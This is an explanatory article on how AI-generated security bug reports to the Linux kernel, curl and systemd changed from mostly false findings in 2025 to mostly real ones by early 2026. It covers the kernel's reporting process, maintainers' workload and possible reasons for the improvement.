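# Greg Kroah-Hartman on AI bug reports to the Linux kernel: from false findings to real ones

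## What Kroah-Hartman said, and how kernel bugs are reported

On 26 March 2026 The Register, a technology news site, published an interview with Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel. He said that AI-generated security reports, until then mostly worthless, had quite suddenly become good. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It sits between a computer's hardware and its applications, and it runs on servers, embedded devices and Android phones. Its developers work in the open and accept bug reports from anyone.

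Months earlier, he said, the kernel's developers had been getting "AI slop", a common name for AI-generated reports that are plainly wrong or low quality and that nobody checked before sending. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog, Kroah-Hartman called the slop "kind of funny" and said it had not really worried the team. Then, about a month before the interview, "the world switched". The reports still came from AI tools, but now they were real. PC Gamer, which covered the interview, quoted him saying the same of all open source projects (those that publish their code for anyone to read and reuse) and all their security teams.

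Kroah-Hartman could not explain the change and said nobody seemed to know the reason. He suggested that many tools might have improved at once, or that people might have started using them for this kind of work. He was surer that the tools were good and getting better, and said, "We can't ignore this stuff." He mentioned a trial of his own in which one careless prompt had turned up 60 problems, along with proposed fixes.

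These statements are not equally well supported. Kroah-Hartman sees the kernel's incoming security reports himself, so his account of them is firsthand. He is not on every other project's security team, so what he said about those projects must rest largely on what their developers had told him, and nobody could have checked that it was true of "all" of them. He presented his explanation of the cause as a guess. The quoted passages give an experienced person's impressions, without a count of kernel reports or the share that proved correct.

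Kroah-Hartman is a Fellow of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports Linux development. He maintains the stable kernel, the branch through which finished releases continue to receive fixes, according to the Linux Foundation's *My Life as a Linux Kernel Developer and Maintainer* (2026), the page for a webinar he recorded five days after the interview appeared. A maintainer is a developer responsible for one part of the kernel, who reviews the changes that others propose and accepts or rejects them. According to his biography for *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), a keynote at a networking conference in July, he also maintains the code for USB devices, for terminals and for the core shared by all drivers, and belongs to both the kernel's security team and the team that gives vulnerabilities their public numbers. He has been on the security team since it began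 in 2005, as he noted at the start of his talk *Linux Kernel Security Demystified* (2023). He can therefore see the same bug when it is reported, when the fix goes out to users and when the fix gets its number. In his talks he says that he speaks for himself, not for the Linux Foundation or other kernel developers.

On the day the interview came out, Kroah-Hartman repeated its main claim in an online conversation. A security specialist who posts as hanno (2026) had written that he was probably biased towards stories of AI failing. He had attributed one much-publicised set of AI findings to money and expert staff, but good reports were now showing up everywhere, and he was running out of reasons to doubt the tools. "It is real," Kroah-Hartman answered, with a link to the interview. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that a great many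 other products contain, replied next that curl was also getting lots of accurate findings from people using AI tools. Stenberg had been perhaps the best-known complainant about slop, so his agreement counts for more than a bystander's would. In his May blog post *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the rate of 2025.

A developer of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, agreed in the same conversation but with a reservation. He wrote that the reports had improved enormously late in 2025, some months before the switch Kroah-Hartman described. But he said the tools did not understand any security model that was not trivial, so they often reported genuine bugs that were not security problems. Kroah-Hartman's quoted words in the interview do not make clear whether by a "real" report he meant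 one whose bug exists or one whose bug an attacker could use. By July Kroah-Hartman was describing a flood of "security" bug reports against the kernel's networking code, and the quotation marks were his.

Three projects, the kernel, curl and systemd, are decent evidence that something had changed beyond the kernel, but weak evidence for Kroah-Hartman's claim about "all" open source projects. He repeated that claim in June 2026, in his slides for *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, which described the security reports and fixes as real and all open source projects as flooded. The abstract of his keynote that month, *AI and the Linux Kernel* (2026), dates the flood to the previous six months, which puts its start around the new year. The "month ago" in the interview probably marks when good reports became normal, with some good ones arriving earlier.

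### The path of a report

According to Kroah-Hartman's June slides, 5,221 developers working for more than 375 employers got 78,209 changes into the kernel in 2025, or about nine an hour around the clock. No single person can judge bugs across all of that code. The developers divide it into subsystems, such as networking, memory management and USB, and most subsystems have their own maintainer. Much of the reporting procedure exists to get a bug quickly, and at first privately, to the one or two people who understand the affected code. The procedure described below is from spring 2026; the developers later changed how they treat bugs found with AI.

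A bug report starts with a finder, who may be a researcher reading code or someone using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that produces the AI reports. The finder may run the LLM as an agent, meaning in a loop with tools that let it read files, run code and test its own findings.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires the finder to put together four things before writing to anyone: the range of kernel versions that contain the bug, a detailed description with traces of the fault, the conditions under which it occurs (settings, permissions, timing) and a reproducer. A reproducer is a small program or set of steps that triggers the bug, so that a developer can watch the fault happen and later confirm that a fix has removed it. By the kernel's rule, a problem that nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and therefore is not a security bug. That inference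 is too strong, because a fault that depends on rare timing could be dangerous long before anyone can trigger it on demand, but the rule usefully puts the burden of proof on the sender. The developers would also like to know which file and function the finder suspects, and they welcome a tested patch (a proposed change to the code, here usually a fix). Even a wrong patch helps them understand the bug.

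The finder then emails the report in plain text to the maintainers of the affected code and copies the kernel security list, a private email address for reporting urgent kernel vulnerabilities. A script included with the kernel prints the addresses of a source file's maintainers. Someone who still cannot work out whom to contact may write to the list alone, and its members will find the right people and help verify and fix the bug. They almost always need more information than the first email contained, and they may abandon a report if its sender is slow to answer or cannot discuss the findings.

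Many reports go no further than this. Some are false positives, meaning that the reported bug does not exist. Others are duplicates of earlier reports or describe bugs that the developers have already fixed. Still others describe real bugs that are not vulnerabilities. Developers identify these using a threat model, a statement of which attacks the kernel is and is not meant to resist. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel documentation, says that a bug affecting only an outdated kernel is not a vulnerability, since administrators are responsible for keeping their systems up to date. The kernel also has extra protections meant to contain the damage from other bugs, and the failure of one of these is not a vulnerability by itself. Developers still want to hear about such problems, but they handle them as ordinary bugs. For a long time, developers mostly shared an understanding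 of the threat model without writing it down. In his slides for an August 2026 version of *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman lists starting to document it as one of the ways the security team has adapted to AI.

If the bug is a vulnerability, somebody writes a patch or repairs the one that came with the report, and the maintainer reviews it. By the time of the interview, kernel maintainers also had an AI review system, Sashiko, to help. The accepted patch then moves up through what the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes as a chain of trust. Each maintainer collects accepted patches in a separate copy of the source code, called a tree. Top-level maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, to pull those patches into the mainline, the main version of the kernel, which only he can change. He mostly trusts their choices. In one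 older release, he directly chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches. The maintainer of the affected code therefore nearly always decides whether a security fix is correct.

The people involved may keep a vulnerability secret until the fix is released, a period called an embargo. Once a sound fix exists, the reporter or an affected company may ask the kernel security team to delay its release for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow time for testing and large rollouts. If the bug is already public, the team releases the fix at once. Linux distributors, who package the kernel for users, coordinate on their own private list, where the embargo period starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. The security team therefore strongly advises reporters not to write to the distributors until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

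The many people who run an earlier kernel release get mainline fixes through stable releases, which are updates that add fixes to a kernel already in use. These releases are Kroah-Hartman's part of the work. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* requires that the same fix, or an equivalent, already be in the mainline. The fix must also be obviously correct, tested and no longer than 100 lines, and it must solve a problem that really bothers people. A "theoretical" fault qualifies only if someone explains how an attacker could exploit it. Reviewers normally have 48 hours to object to a stable patch, but fixes that come directly from the security team skip this review. About 50 changes a day went into the stable trees in 2025.

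The last step is assigning a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier for a known vulnerability that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A team separate from the security list reviews the fixes that have reached a stable kernel and assigns numbers to those that might matter for security. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the team is deliberately overcautious because almost any kernel bug could be exploitable, often in ways that nobody sees when fixing it. In 2025 it assigned about 100 CVEs a week, roughly one for every fifteen changes the kernel accepted. That made the kernel project the largest issuer of CVEs in the world, according to a post by Kroah-Hartman that LWN, a news site for Linux developers, quoted in December 2025.

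A CVE marks a fix, whoever or whatever found the bug, and its date depends partly on when the team had time, so those numbers don't measure AI bug reports. In July 2026, more than 400 kernel CVEs came out on a single Sunday. Kroah-Hartman explained in an email that they had been waiting while six straight weeks of conferences and holidays kept him from the queue. But he also said that the number of bugs found with LLMs was still rising.

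### What a false report costs

The crudest slop may be easy to reject, but a maintainer can seldom call a report false without doing much of the checking that a true one would need: finding the code, following the path the report describes, running the reproducer if there is one, and asking whether the required conditions can ever occur together. In an earlier post, under his username gregkh, Kroah-Hartman complained about reports that were totally false because the tool could not parse C, the programming language of most of the kernel. The senders had not tested the changes they proposed. Somebody who reads C well has to go through the same code to establish that a tool has misread it.

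That person is also likely to drop other work to do it. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports on the kernel security list, wrote in a January 2026 LWN comment, *Nice post!*, that maintainers respond quickly to every report the team forwards and give it top priority even when it is of low importance. He added that those who get their first report are extra careful. He meant this as praise, and it is a good reason to trust the process. But it also means that maintainers lose time for other work when a report is false, and most of them have day jobs as well.

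The best figures come from curl. In *Death by a thousand slops*, a blog post from July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team, each for perhaps half an hour and sometimes as long as three hours. That adds up to between one and a half and twelve hours of work per report. Only about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so even at the low end the team worked about 30 hours for each one it found. Some members might have only three hours a week in total for curl. Stenberg estimated that AI slop made up about a fifth of submissions, and he complained of careless human reports too. He was considering whether to stop paying rewards for bugs. The kernel can spread its reports over many more maintainers, which may partly explain why Kroah-Hartman's team could find slop funny.

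Maintainers kept complaining about AI-generated reports after the switch Kroah-Hartman described from false findings to real ones, because a report can be right about the bug and still take more time than it should. By September 2026 the kernel developers had added a section on AI to their reporting rules, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. It describes AI-generated reports as often far too long, cluttered with formatting marks and padded with theoretical consequences, so that the affected file and version are hard to find. The resulting overload sometimes forces maintainers to ignore reports. *AI Coding Assistants*, the documentation's instructions for the AI tools themselves, requires a tool to state openly what it could not build, test or reproduce, because maintainers "currently waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes.

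An accurate report makes more work for maintainers than a false one, even when it is well written. They are done with a false report once they have refuted it, but an accurate one still needs a patch, a review and a stable release, and often a CVE. They also can't responsibly ignore it, because the next person to run a similar tool may find the same bug and have no intention of reporting it.

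## The record of reports, 2025 to early 2026

The kernel security list is private, so outsiders cannot count the reports sent to it. But Kroah-Hartman and other maintainers had been writing about AI reports since at least mid-2025, mostly in short social media posts, and some of them gave rough numbers. Many of these posts are complaints, which people tend to write on bad days. Still, a post from July 2025 is better evidence about that month than its author's memory of it the following spring.

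### False reports to the kernel

Around 11 June 2025, Christian Brauner, who maintains the code that all the kernel's file systems share, wrote that the filesystem developers' mailing list had received a bunch of bug reports in the previous 24 hours that some bot had almost certainly generated. The reports even concerned modified kernels that the mainline developers do not maintain. He wrote that the kernel security list also seemed to be getting "really strange" reports that presented normal system behaviour as a vulnerability, and added sarcastically that he couldn't wait for the next six months.

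A bug report can be accurate but worthless if it describes normal behaviour. In *Documentation*, a set of three proposed changes to the kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) later gave the example of a complaint that "root can load modules". Root is the administrator's account, and a module is code that the administrator can add to a running kernel. A malicious module can take over the machine, but only root can load one, and root already controls the machine, so an attacker gains nothing.

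A systemd developer replied to Brauner with worse examples. In two weeks, systemd's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities, had received at least four reports that were clearly LLM output. The reproducers used commands that do not exist. One report offered "comprehensive technical evidence" that CVE-2023-XXXXX was a critical vulnerability in systemd-boot, which starts the operating system. A real CVE number would have had digits in place of the Xs, so the sender had probably not read the report carefully before submitting it.

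On 15 July, Kroah-Hartman complained about tools that could not parse C. He wrote the complaint as a parody of factory signs that count the days since the last accident, with the count at zero, and added that he was seeing "multiple" reports from such tools each week. He asked why people thought an LLM could do better than a compiler, which has to parse all of a program's C code correctly to translate it into machine instructions.

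Several people who replied wondered what the senders wanted, and one suggested a line for their CVs. Kroah-Hartman thought there were easier ways to get one, such as contributing to staging, the kernel's area for code that is not yet up to standard. The kernel had accepted more than ten patches from newcomers there the day before. Another commenter thought many senders sincerely believed in the tools and saw themselves only as messengers, so it never occurred to them to check anything. If so, telling them to be honest would not have helped much.

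Around 21 November 2025, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the security team was averaging about one "AI-hallucinated" report a week, which he thought was probably not bad compared with other projects. (The dates of all three posts come from their identifiers, which encode the time of writing. LWN reprinted the November post in its *Quote of the week* (2025).) Taken literally, this count and the "multiple" he gave in July mean that false reports had become rarer. But "multiple" may have meant two or three, and both counts come from wry remarks he made between other jobs.

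### How a false report fails

The buffer overflow, a classic C bug, is the clearest example of how these reports fail. Stenberg published a list of 21 slop reports in July 2025, and six of them allege a buffer overflow in their titles. A buffer is a fixed-size stretch of memory. If a program copies something too long into it, the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it, and an attacker who controls the excess can sometimes take over the program. C doesn't prevent this, so people and tools search for overflows by looking for places where the program copies data without first checking its length.

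Code that copies text without checking its length is easy to find, and most of it is harmless. Every function that calls the copying code may have already checked the length, or the text may be a short fixed phrase. Whoever checks the report has to trace the text back through all the callers. If none of them can pass on anything too long, the bug does not exist, even though every line of code in the report is real and the description sounds right.

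Other reports can be ruled out sooner. A reproducer that calls a nonexistent command fails as soon as somebody runs it. Two of the titles on Stenberg's list place the overflow in strcpy, a standard C function that copies text without checking its length. C programmers already know this, so a report has to identify code that calls strcpy unsafely. Another title places the overflow in a test server that curl's own developers use, so it would have posed little risk to ordinary users even if it had been real.

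The maintainer can also test a proposed fix. If it doesn't change the program's behaviour, it probably hasn't fixed anything. In his proposed rules, Tarreau also tells people to seriously question any report for which their AI tool cannot produce a working reproducer.

Maintainers would like to reject slop without all this work. In slides for a talk in Brussels on 1 February 2026, Stenberg listed some giveaways: too much politeness, perfect English, unnecessary capital letters, and long dashes. These show that an AI wrote the text, but not whether the code has the reported bug. They were a good reason to distrust a report when nearly all AI reports were false. Once good reports began to arrive in the same style, maintainers could no longer use them as a shortcut.

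### curl and its bounty

Unlike the kernel security team, curl paid for vulnerability reports. The project started its bounty in April 2019 with HackerOne, a company that runs a website for reporting vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. An LLM can write a plausible report at almost no cost, so even a tiny chance of $1,100 makes submitting one worthwhile for some people.

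On 6 May 2025 Stenberg announced, in a post that Willison copied to his own blog, that everyone submitting a report to curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He added that curl still hadn't seen a single valid report made with AI help. By July he thought bans were fairly ineffective, because a banned user could open a new account. He and his colleagues had just dealt with eight bad reports in one week, when the year's average was about two submissions of any kind per week.

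Stenberg considered charging a fee, refunded for proper reports, but it seemed hostile for a project that wanted to be open to everyone. He also doubted that ending the rewards would stop the flood, since many senders seemed to think they were helping. He decided to try ending them anyway, and on 26 January 2026 he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) that the rewards would stop on 31 January, in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

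curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, at the same time. Within a month the team regretted this. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake and said that from 1 March curl would take reports through HackerOne again, still without paying for them.

The reports changed after that. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop*, a post from October 2026, that slop reports had been practically gone since the spring. In April he had dated the change to the day curl returned to HackerOne. By then 15 or 16% of reports were proving to be vulnerabilities, compared with about 5% in the first half of 2025, which was as good as the rate in 2024, before the slop. Reports were also coming in about twice as fast as in 2025, and more of the rest described other real bugs.

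In the first half of 2025, curl received two reports a week, of which one in twenty was genuine, or roughly one real vulnerability every ten weeks. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) recorded seven reports for the week ending 11 April 2026, one of which the team had confirmed. One week is a small sample, but its rate of about 14% is close to the rate he gave for the spring as a whole. If that week was typical, curl was receiving between three and four times as many reports as in the first half of 2025 and confirming about ten times as many vulnerabilities. In late May, the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project, with half of the release cycle still to go.

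When someone asked Stenberg why the quality had changed suddenly in March, he answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer overlooks the end of curl's bounty only a month earlier, which alone could have raised the share of good reports by driving away people who were guessing for money. But ending the bounty could hardly have doubled the number of reports, and it gave skilled researchers less reason to send their findings, so something else must explain the extra vulnerabilities. Better tools and the end of the bounty probably both caused the rise from 5% to 15%, but curl's figures don't show how much each contributed.

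The kernel security team offered no rewards for bug reports. When Kroah-Hartman mentioned that he got one hallucinated report a week, someone replied that the number must be so low because nothing was there to "pervert the incentives". The figures from curl, which did offer rewards, give this idea little support. Stenberg classed about a fifth of curl's submissions in the first half of 2025 as AI slop, which works out at less than one every two weeks. Kroah-Hartman was getting several false reports a week that July. The kernel is a much bigger program and a more famous target, so the comparison is unfair to it, but plenty of people evidently sent slop without any hope of payment.

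### The first good reports

curl received a valid AI-assisted report on 11 August 2025, three months after Stenberg wrote that he had never seen one. It came from Big Sleep, a Google team that uses an AI agent to search for unknown vulnerabilities. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg called it the first report to curl that seemed to have used AI to find a security problem accurately. He could not tell how much of the work people had done, and said that dealing with the team had felt "very human".

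In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a real flaw in curl's support for an old method of logging in to file servers. It did not get a CVE, but only because other bugs had broken the feature so badly that nobody could reach the flaw. The developers deleted the feature. Rogers then sent a list of over 200 possible problems, which he had found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The curl team made about 50 fixes from the list. The rest were false positives, trivial, or matters on which the developers disagreed. He later sent lists of 47 and 158 more. On 23 September, Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle reported another real vulnerability that an AI tool had helped to find, and he also sent lists of possible problems.

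Within weeks, two people had sent curl more than 400 suspected issues. Stenberg was impressed but unwilling to call it a revolution, since curl normally fixes several hundred bugs in each release. He also noted that the "AI slop avalanche" was continuing. The good reports still came from only a handful of professionals with specialised tools. Anyone who saw the average report in autumn 2025, but not Rogers's list, would have concluded that AI was no use for finding vulnerabilities.

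By November, the kernel had its first publicly acknowledged example of a real bug found with AI. Kroah-Hartman mentioned it in the same post where he counted hallucinated reports. It was a security bug, and the people who had recently found it with an AI tool had checked it before writing to the team and had supplied a patch. A developer from another project replied that it had also received a bunch of apparently AI-generated reports that proved to be real. They included working reproducers, although the bugs lay outside what the project normally treated as a security matter. Systemd's reports improved sharply late in 2025, according to Luca Boccassi, the systemd developer who replied to Kroah-Hartman about this in March.

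The kernel, curl and systemd had all received good AI reports before the end of 2025, but none of these maintainers described them as normal at the time. Boccassi came closest, though he was looking back from spring 2026.

### How many reports reached the kernel

The best numbers for the kernel security list come from a comment Tarreau posted on LWN at the end of March 2026, which Willison copied to his blog on 3 April. Tarreau wrote that the list had received two or three reports a week "maybe two years ago" and "probably" ten a week over the previous year, an increase he attributed entirely to AI slop. Since the beginning of 2026, it had received five to ten a day. He said most of these were correct, and the team had needed to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

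| Period | Reports per week | Growth from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Around early 2024 | 2–3 | |
| Roughly 2025 | about 10 | 3 to 5 times |
| From January 2026 | 35–70 | 3.5 to 7 times |

Reports grew by a factor of 12 to 35 over two years, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. The weekly figure for 2026 is based on reports arriving all seven days. Tarreau said Tuesdays and Fridays were the worst days. If hardly anything came in at weekends, the weekly total would be 25 to 50, or 8 to 25 times the level of early 2024. Some of the new reports were duplicates, so the number of different bugs grew less than the number of emails.

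Tarreau's middle figure is hard to reconcile with Kroah-Hartman's. If slop accounted for the whole increase from two or three reports a week to ten, the list was receiving seven or eight slop reports a week. Kroah-Hartman, who reads the same list, counted about one in November. Perhaps he counted only reports of bugs that did not exist, while Tarreau also counted careless reports of trivial or irrelevant bugs. November may have been quiet, or one of them may have misremembered, since they answer these emails and have little reason to count them. Both figures could be off by a factor of several.

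Tarreau had said that most reports were correct, but less than a month later, in the rules he proposed on 26 April, he wrote that the majority of bugs reported to the security team were "just regular bugs" that their senders had wrongly labelled as security bugs. Both statements can be true if "correct" means that the bug exists. By that standard the reports had improved greatly, even though most did not describe vulnerabilities.

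The number of false reports had not necessarily fallen. At 35 reports a week, nearly 80% had to be correct to keep the number of false ones at the 2025 level of seven or eight. At 70 a week, almost 90% had to be correct. "Most" could easily mean less than that. The maintainers may have had more false reports to refute in March 2026 than in 2025, when false reports were their main complaint, and noticed them less because there were so many real ones.

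Tarreau did not know how long the pace would last. He suspected people were now reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and he hoped developers were working through an old backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, replied on 31 March that this would hold only if developers applied the same scrutiny to new code before accepting it. The pace showed no sign of easing over the next few weeks, and on 8 May Tarreau compared reading the security list to taking a shower under Niagara Falls.

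### Was it a month?

Kroah-Hartman said in the interview that "something happened a month ago", which points to late February 2026. Other observers dated the change anywhere from the previous autumn to March. Linus Torvalds gave one of the earlier dates at a Linux Foundation conference in May. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* quotes him as saying that AI tools had become good enough for a lot of people in the last six months, and that each of the last two kernel releases contained about 20% more changes than had been usual for years.

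| Who | When they spoke | Their date for the change | What they said had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boccassi | Late March 2026 | Late 2025 | Quality of reports to systemd |
| Torvalds | May 2026 | About November 2025 | Usefulness of AI tools to developers |
| Kroah-Hartman, talk abstract | June 2026 | About the new year | Number of AI bug reports to the kernel |
| Tarreau | End of March 2026 | Start of January 2026 | Number of reports to the kernel security list |
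| hanno | Late March 2026 | Single cases early in 2026, larger numbers "very recently" | Valid AI reports to open source projects |
| Kroah-Hartman, interview | March 2026 | Late February 2026 | Real reports in place of slop |
| Stenberg | May 2026 | "Maybe" March 2026 | Quality of reports to curl |

If AI bug reports had suddenly become good in late February, there should have been almost no good ones before then, the number of reports should have stayed level through January, and maintainers of different projects should all remember the change happening in roughly the same month. If the reports had improved gradually, a few good ones should have appeared months before the rest, probably from specialists first. Maintainers would then disagree about the date, because each would remember when the change became large enough to matter to them.

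In much of the record, the change looks gradual. Good reports reached curl in August and September and the kernel by November, and the dates in the table spread over at least four months. Kroah-Hartman and Tarreau read the same private list, yet their dates differ by nearly two months. Some of the spread comes from approximate phrases such as "six months" and "the beginning of the year". Tarreau was also dating an increase in the number of reports, whereas Kroah-Hartman was describing their quality. Tarreau wrote that most reports were "now" correct, but he did not say that most had been correct in January.

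Some evidence suggests that the change came abruptly in early 2026. Stenberg later recalled that junk reports to curl were really intense in 2025 and early 2026, and he ended the bounty on the last day of January because of them. He said the slop had stopped being a problem by the start of March. That is a very fast change, even allowing for the end of the rewards, and it falls close to the date Kroah-Hartman gave. Hanno also described the numbers as taking off only shortly before the interview. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number of vulnerabilities the kernel project recorded in each release stayed near 500 until version 7.0 in the spring, then jumped to about 1,200, although a count of fixes can only date the reports loosely.

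A steady rise in good reports can feel like a sudden change to the maintainer reading them. In an invented example, a project gets seven false AI reports a week from November to March. It also gets one good report a week in November, and that number doubles each month. Good reports make up an eighth of all AI reports in November, just over a fifth in December, a little over a third in January, more than half in February and about 70% in March. The growth rate never changes, but a maintainer who sensibly expected each report to be wrong in January would need to reverse that expectation by March.

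Reports to the kernel probably followed a similar pattern over the winter, but faster. Most likely, a few good reports arrived from August 2025, the number of reports surged from about January 2026, and real bugs began to outnumber false ones in February or March. Kroah-Hartman's "month ago" fits that last change fairly well. It is too late for the surge, according to Tarreau and to Kroah-Hartman's own account in June, and about six months too late for the first accurate AI report to curl.

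Accounts from other projects make it less likely that the trend was limited to the three already discussed. In April Stenberg asked on social media whether other open source projects were seeing it too, and people from 27 besides curl said yes, among them Firefox, Python, Git and the kernel. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed nothing had little reason to answer. But the projects that answered have different developers and rules for reporting bugs, and many share little code, so a change in how any one project handled its reports could not have affected them all within the same few months.

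## Why the reports may have improved

Kroah-Hartman guessed that the tools had improved or that more people had started using them to look for bugs. In the longer quotation in PC Gamer, he added that the reports came from many different groups and companies. He thought the tools must have passed some inflection point, and wondered whether the ones people run on their own computers had improved or whether people had figured something out.

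These guesses suggest four explanations. The models may have become stronger. People may have started running them as agents that test a suspected bug before anyone reports it. Searching may have become cheap enough for many more people to try it. And the people who send reports may have started checking them. All four could be true, and they would multiply each other's effects. If twice as many people searched with tools twice as good, they would produce about four times as many real reports. That makes it hard to say how much each explanation contributed, though the evidence rules out some of them as the only cause.

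### How an LLM finds a bug

The older automated way to find bugs is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see which ones crash it. An LLM starts by reading the source code and looks for possible bugs, typically places where one piece of code relies on a condition that another doesn't guarantee. It then traces how data moves through the program to judge whether an outsider's input could reach the suspect line. If it is running as an agent, it can also build the program, write an input that should trigger the bug, and run the program on that input.

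Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an example in February 2026. They had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. Fuzzing and analysing the code directly turned up nothing significant. Claude then went through the record of past changes and found one that concerned security. It looked for other places where the program called the same function, found one that still had the problem, and made a file that crashed the program.

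Unlike a fuzzer, an LLM also reads comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for one another. In an example Stenberg gave from curl, the comment above a function described one of its arguments as optional, but the code always used that argument and would have crashed without it. The tool correctly reported the mismatch. The comment was wrong, so the developers corrected it. Stenberg pointed out that an outdated comment can also lead the tool to report a bug that isn't there.

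Different steps would have caught the false reports of 2025. A chatbot that answers without looking at the code can invent a function name. *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg's talk about curl's worst reports, describes this fault. An LLM that can search the real files will find no such function. The buffer overflow that an earlier check makes impossible is harder to rule out, because a careless trace through the code can miss the check. But an agent that tries to trigger the overflow will fail. Running the test therefore removes most of the false reports described earlier.

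Memory errors suit this kind of test well. A developer can build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports when the program accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors because they are relatively easy to confirm, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. Memory errors are also common in C code such as the kernel's, so the kernel was a natural place for the method to succeed early.

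An agent that reports only the bugs it can confirm by testing will miss some real ones, because a fault that depends on rare timing may never appear in a test. A successful test also doesn't prove that a bug is a security problem. For example, a test of whether root can load a module will always succeed, but that doesn't help an attacker. This may be why the systemd and kernel developers were still complaining in spring 2026 about reports of real bugs that were not security bugs.

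### Stronger models

If the reports improved because models got stronger, a newer model should do better than an older one at the same task. The security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) made this comparison on kernel code in May 2025, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had been searching by hand for vulnerabilities in ksmbd, a file server inside the kernel, and had found one in the code that logs users in, where the kernel could keep using memory after releasing it.

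Heelan used this bug as a test. He selected about 3,300 lines of code, enough to contain everything needed to understand the bug, and told the models which type of bug to look for. They had no tools and could only read. In 100 runs each, OpenAI's o3 found the bug 8 times, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it 3 times and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. In 66 runs o3 concluded that there was no bug, and 28 of its reports were false alarms. (These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.)

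Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands the server accepts. It found the known bug in only one of 100 runs. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan found a similar bug, previously unknown to him, in the code that logs users out. An LLM had thus found a new kernel vulnerability ten months before Kroah-Hartman's interview, without an agent or any special software. Heelan estimated the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. He had the expertise to separate the two, but a less expert user might have sent the noise to the kernel developers.

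Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers named above, made a comparison closer to the date of the interview. He searched the kernel with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and described the work in a conference talk that Michael Lynch recounts in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026). Using Opus 4.6, Carlini found several kernel vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over a network, and he said he had never found one before. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which was then about six months old, found only a small fraction of them.

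One of these bugs dates from September 2003. A developer had set aside 112 bytes for another of the kernel's file servers to keep a copy of its last reply, which was enough for the replies it had to keep at the time. Somebody later added a kind of reply that could exceed 1,000 bytes, and nobody enlarged the space. Each piece of code looks reasonable by itself, which probably helped the bug survive for more than 22 years.

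Lynch's account gives no counts for the older models, and Carlini works for the company that sells the new one. Still, Heelan's test had shown a similar gap between older models. Anthropic also measured progress with CyberGym, a set of tasks in which an LLM must reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.5 was close to solving all the tasks in late 2025. They added in a companion post (2026) that Claude's success rate on CyberGym had doubled in four months.

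The dates of the new models can be set beside the dates of the reports:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Anthropic is testing Opus 4.5; reports to systemd improve |
| From January 2026 | The kernel security list receives five to ten reports a day |
| By 18 January | Agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write working exploits |
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 |
| 22 February | Carlini reports the 2003 bug to the kernel developers |
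| Late February | The "switch" in Kroah-Hartman's account |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |

The January entry for agents comes from Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026). Heelan asked agents to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, for a previously unknown bug in a small JavaScript interpreter. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. These models were therefore already very capable before Opus 4.6 was released. The release date for Opus 4.6 comes from Cyber Security News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Released with Improved Cybersecurity* (2026).

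Opus 4.6 came out too late to explain the surge of reports in January, and Mythos Preview, which Willison covered when Anthropic announced it, came after the interview. If models were the main cause, those of late 2025 must have started the surge and Opus 4.6 added to it. The dates fit this explanation fairly well, but almost any dates would have, because Anthropic alone released at least five models between August 2025 and April 2026, and a change in any month would have come soon after a release. The side-by-side comparisons by Heelan and Carlini are better evidence than the timing that models had become stronger.

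### Agents that test their own findings

Testing should lower the share of false reports even if the model stays the same. In Heelan's smaller experiment, o3 made 36 reports, of which 8, or 22%, were right. A perfect test would have removed the 28 false reports and left only the 8 correct ones, though no real test is perfect. Heelan also argued in the comments under his post that with some way to verify the results, it doesn't matter if the LLM produces 99% nonsense.

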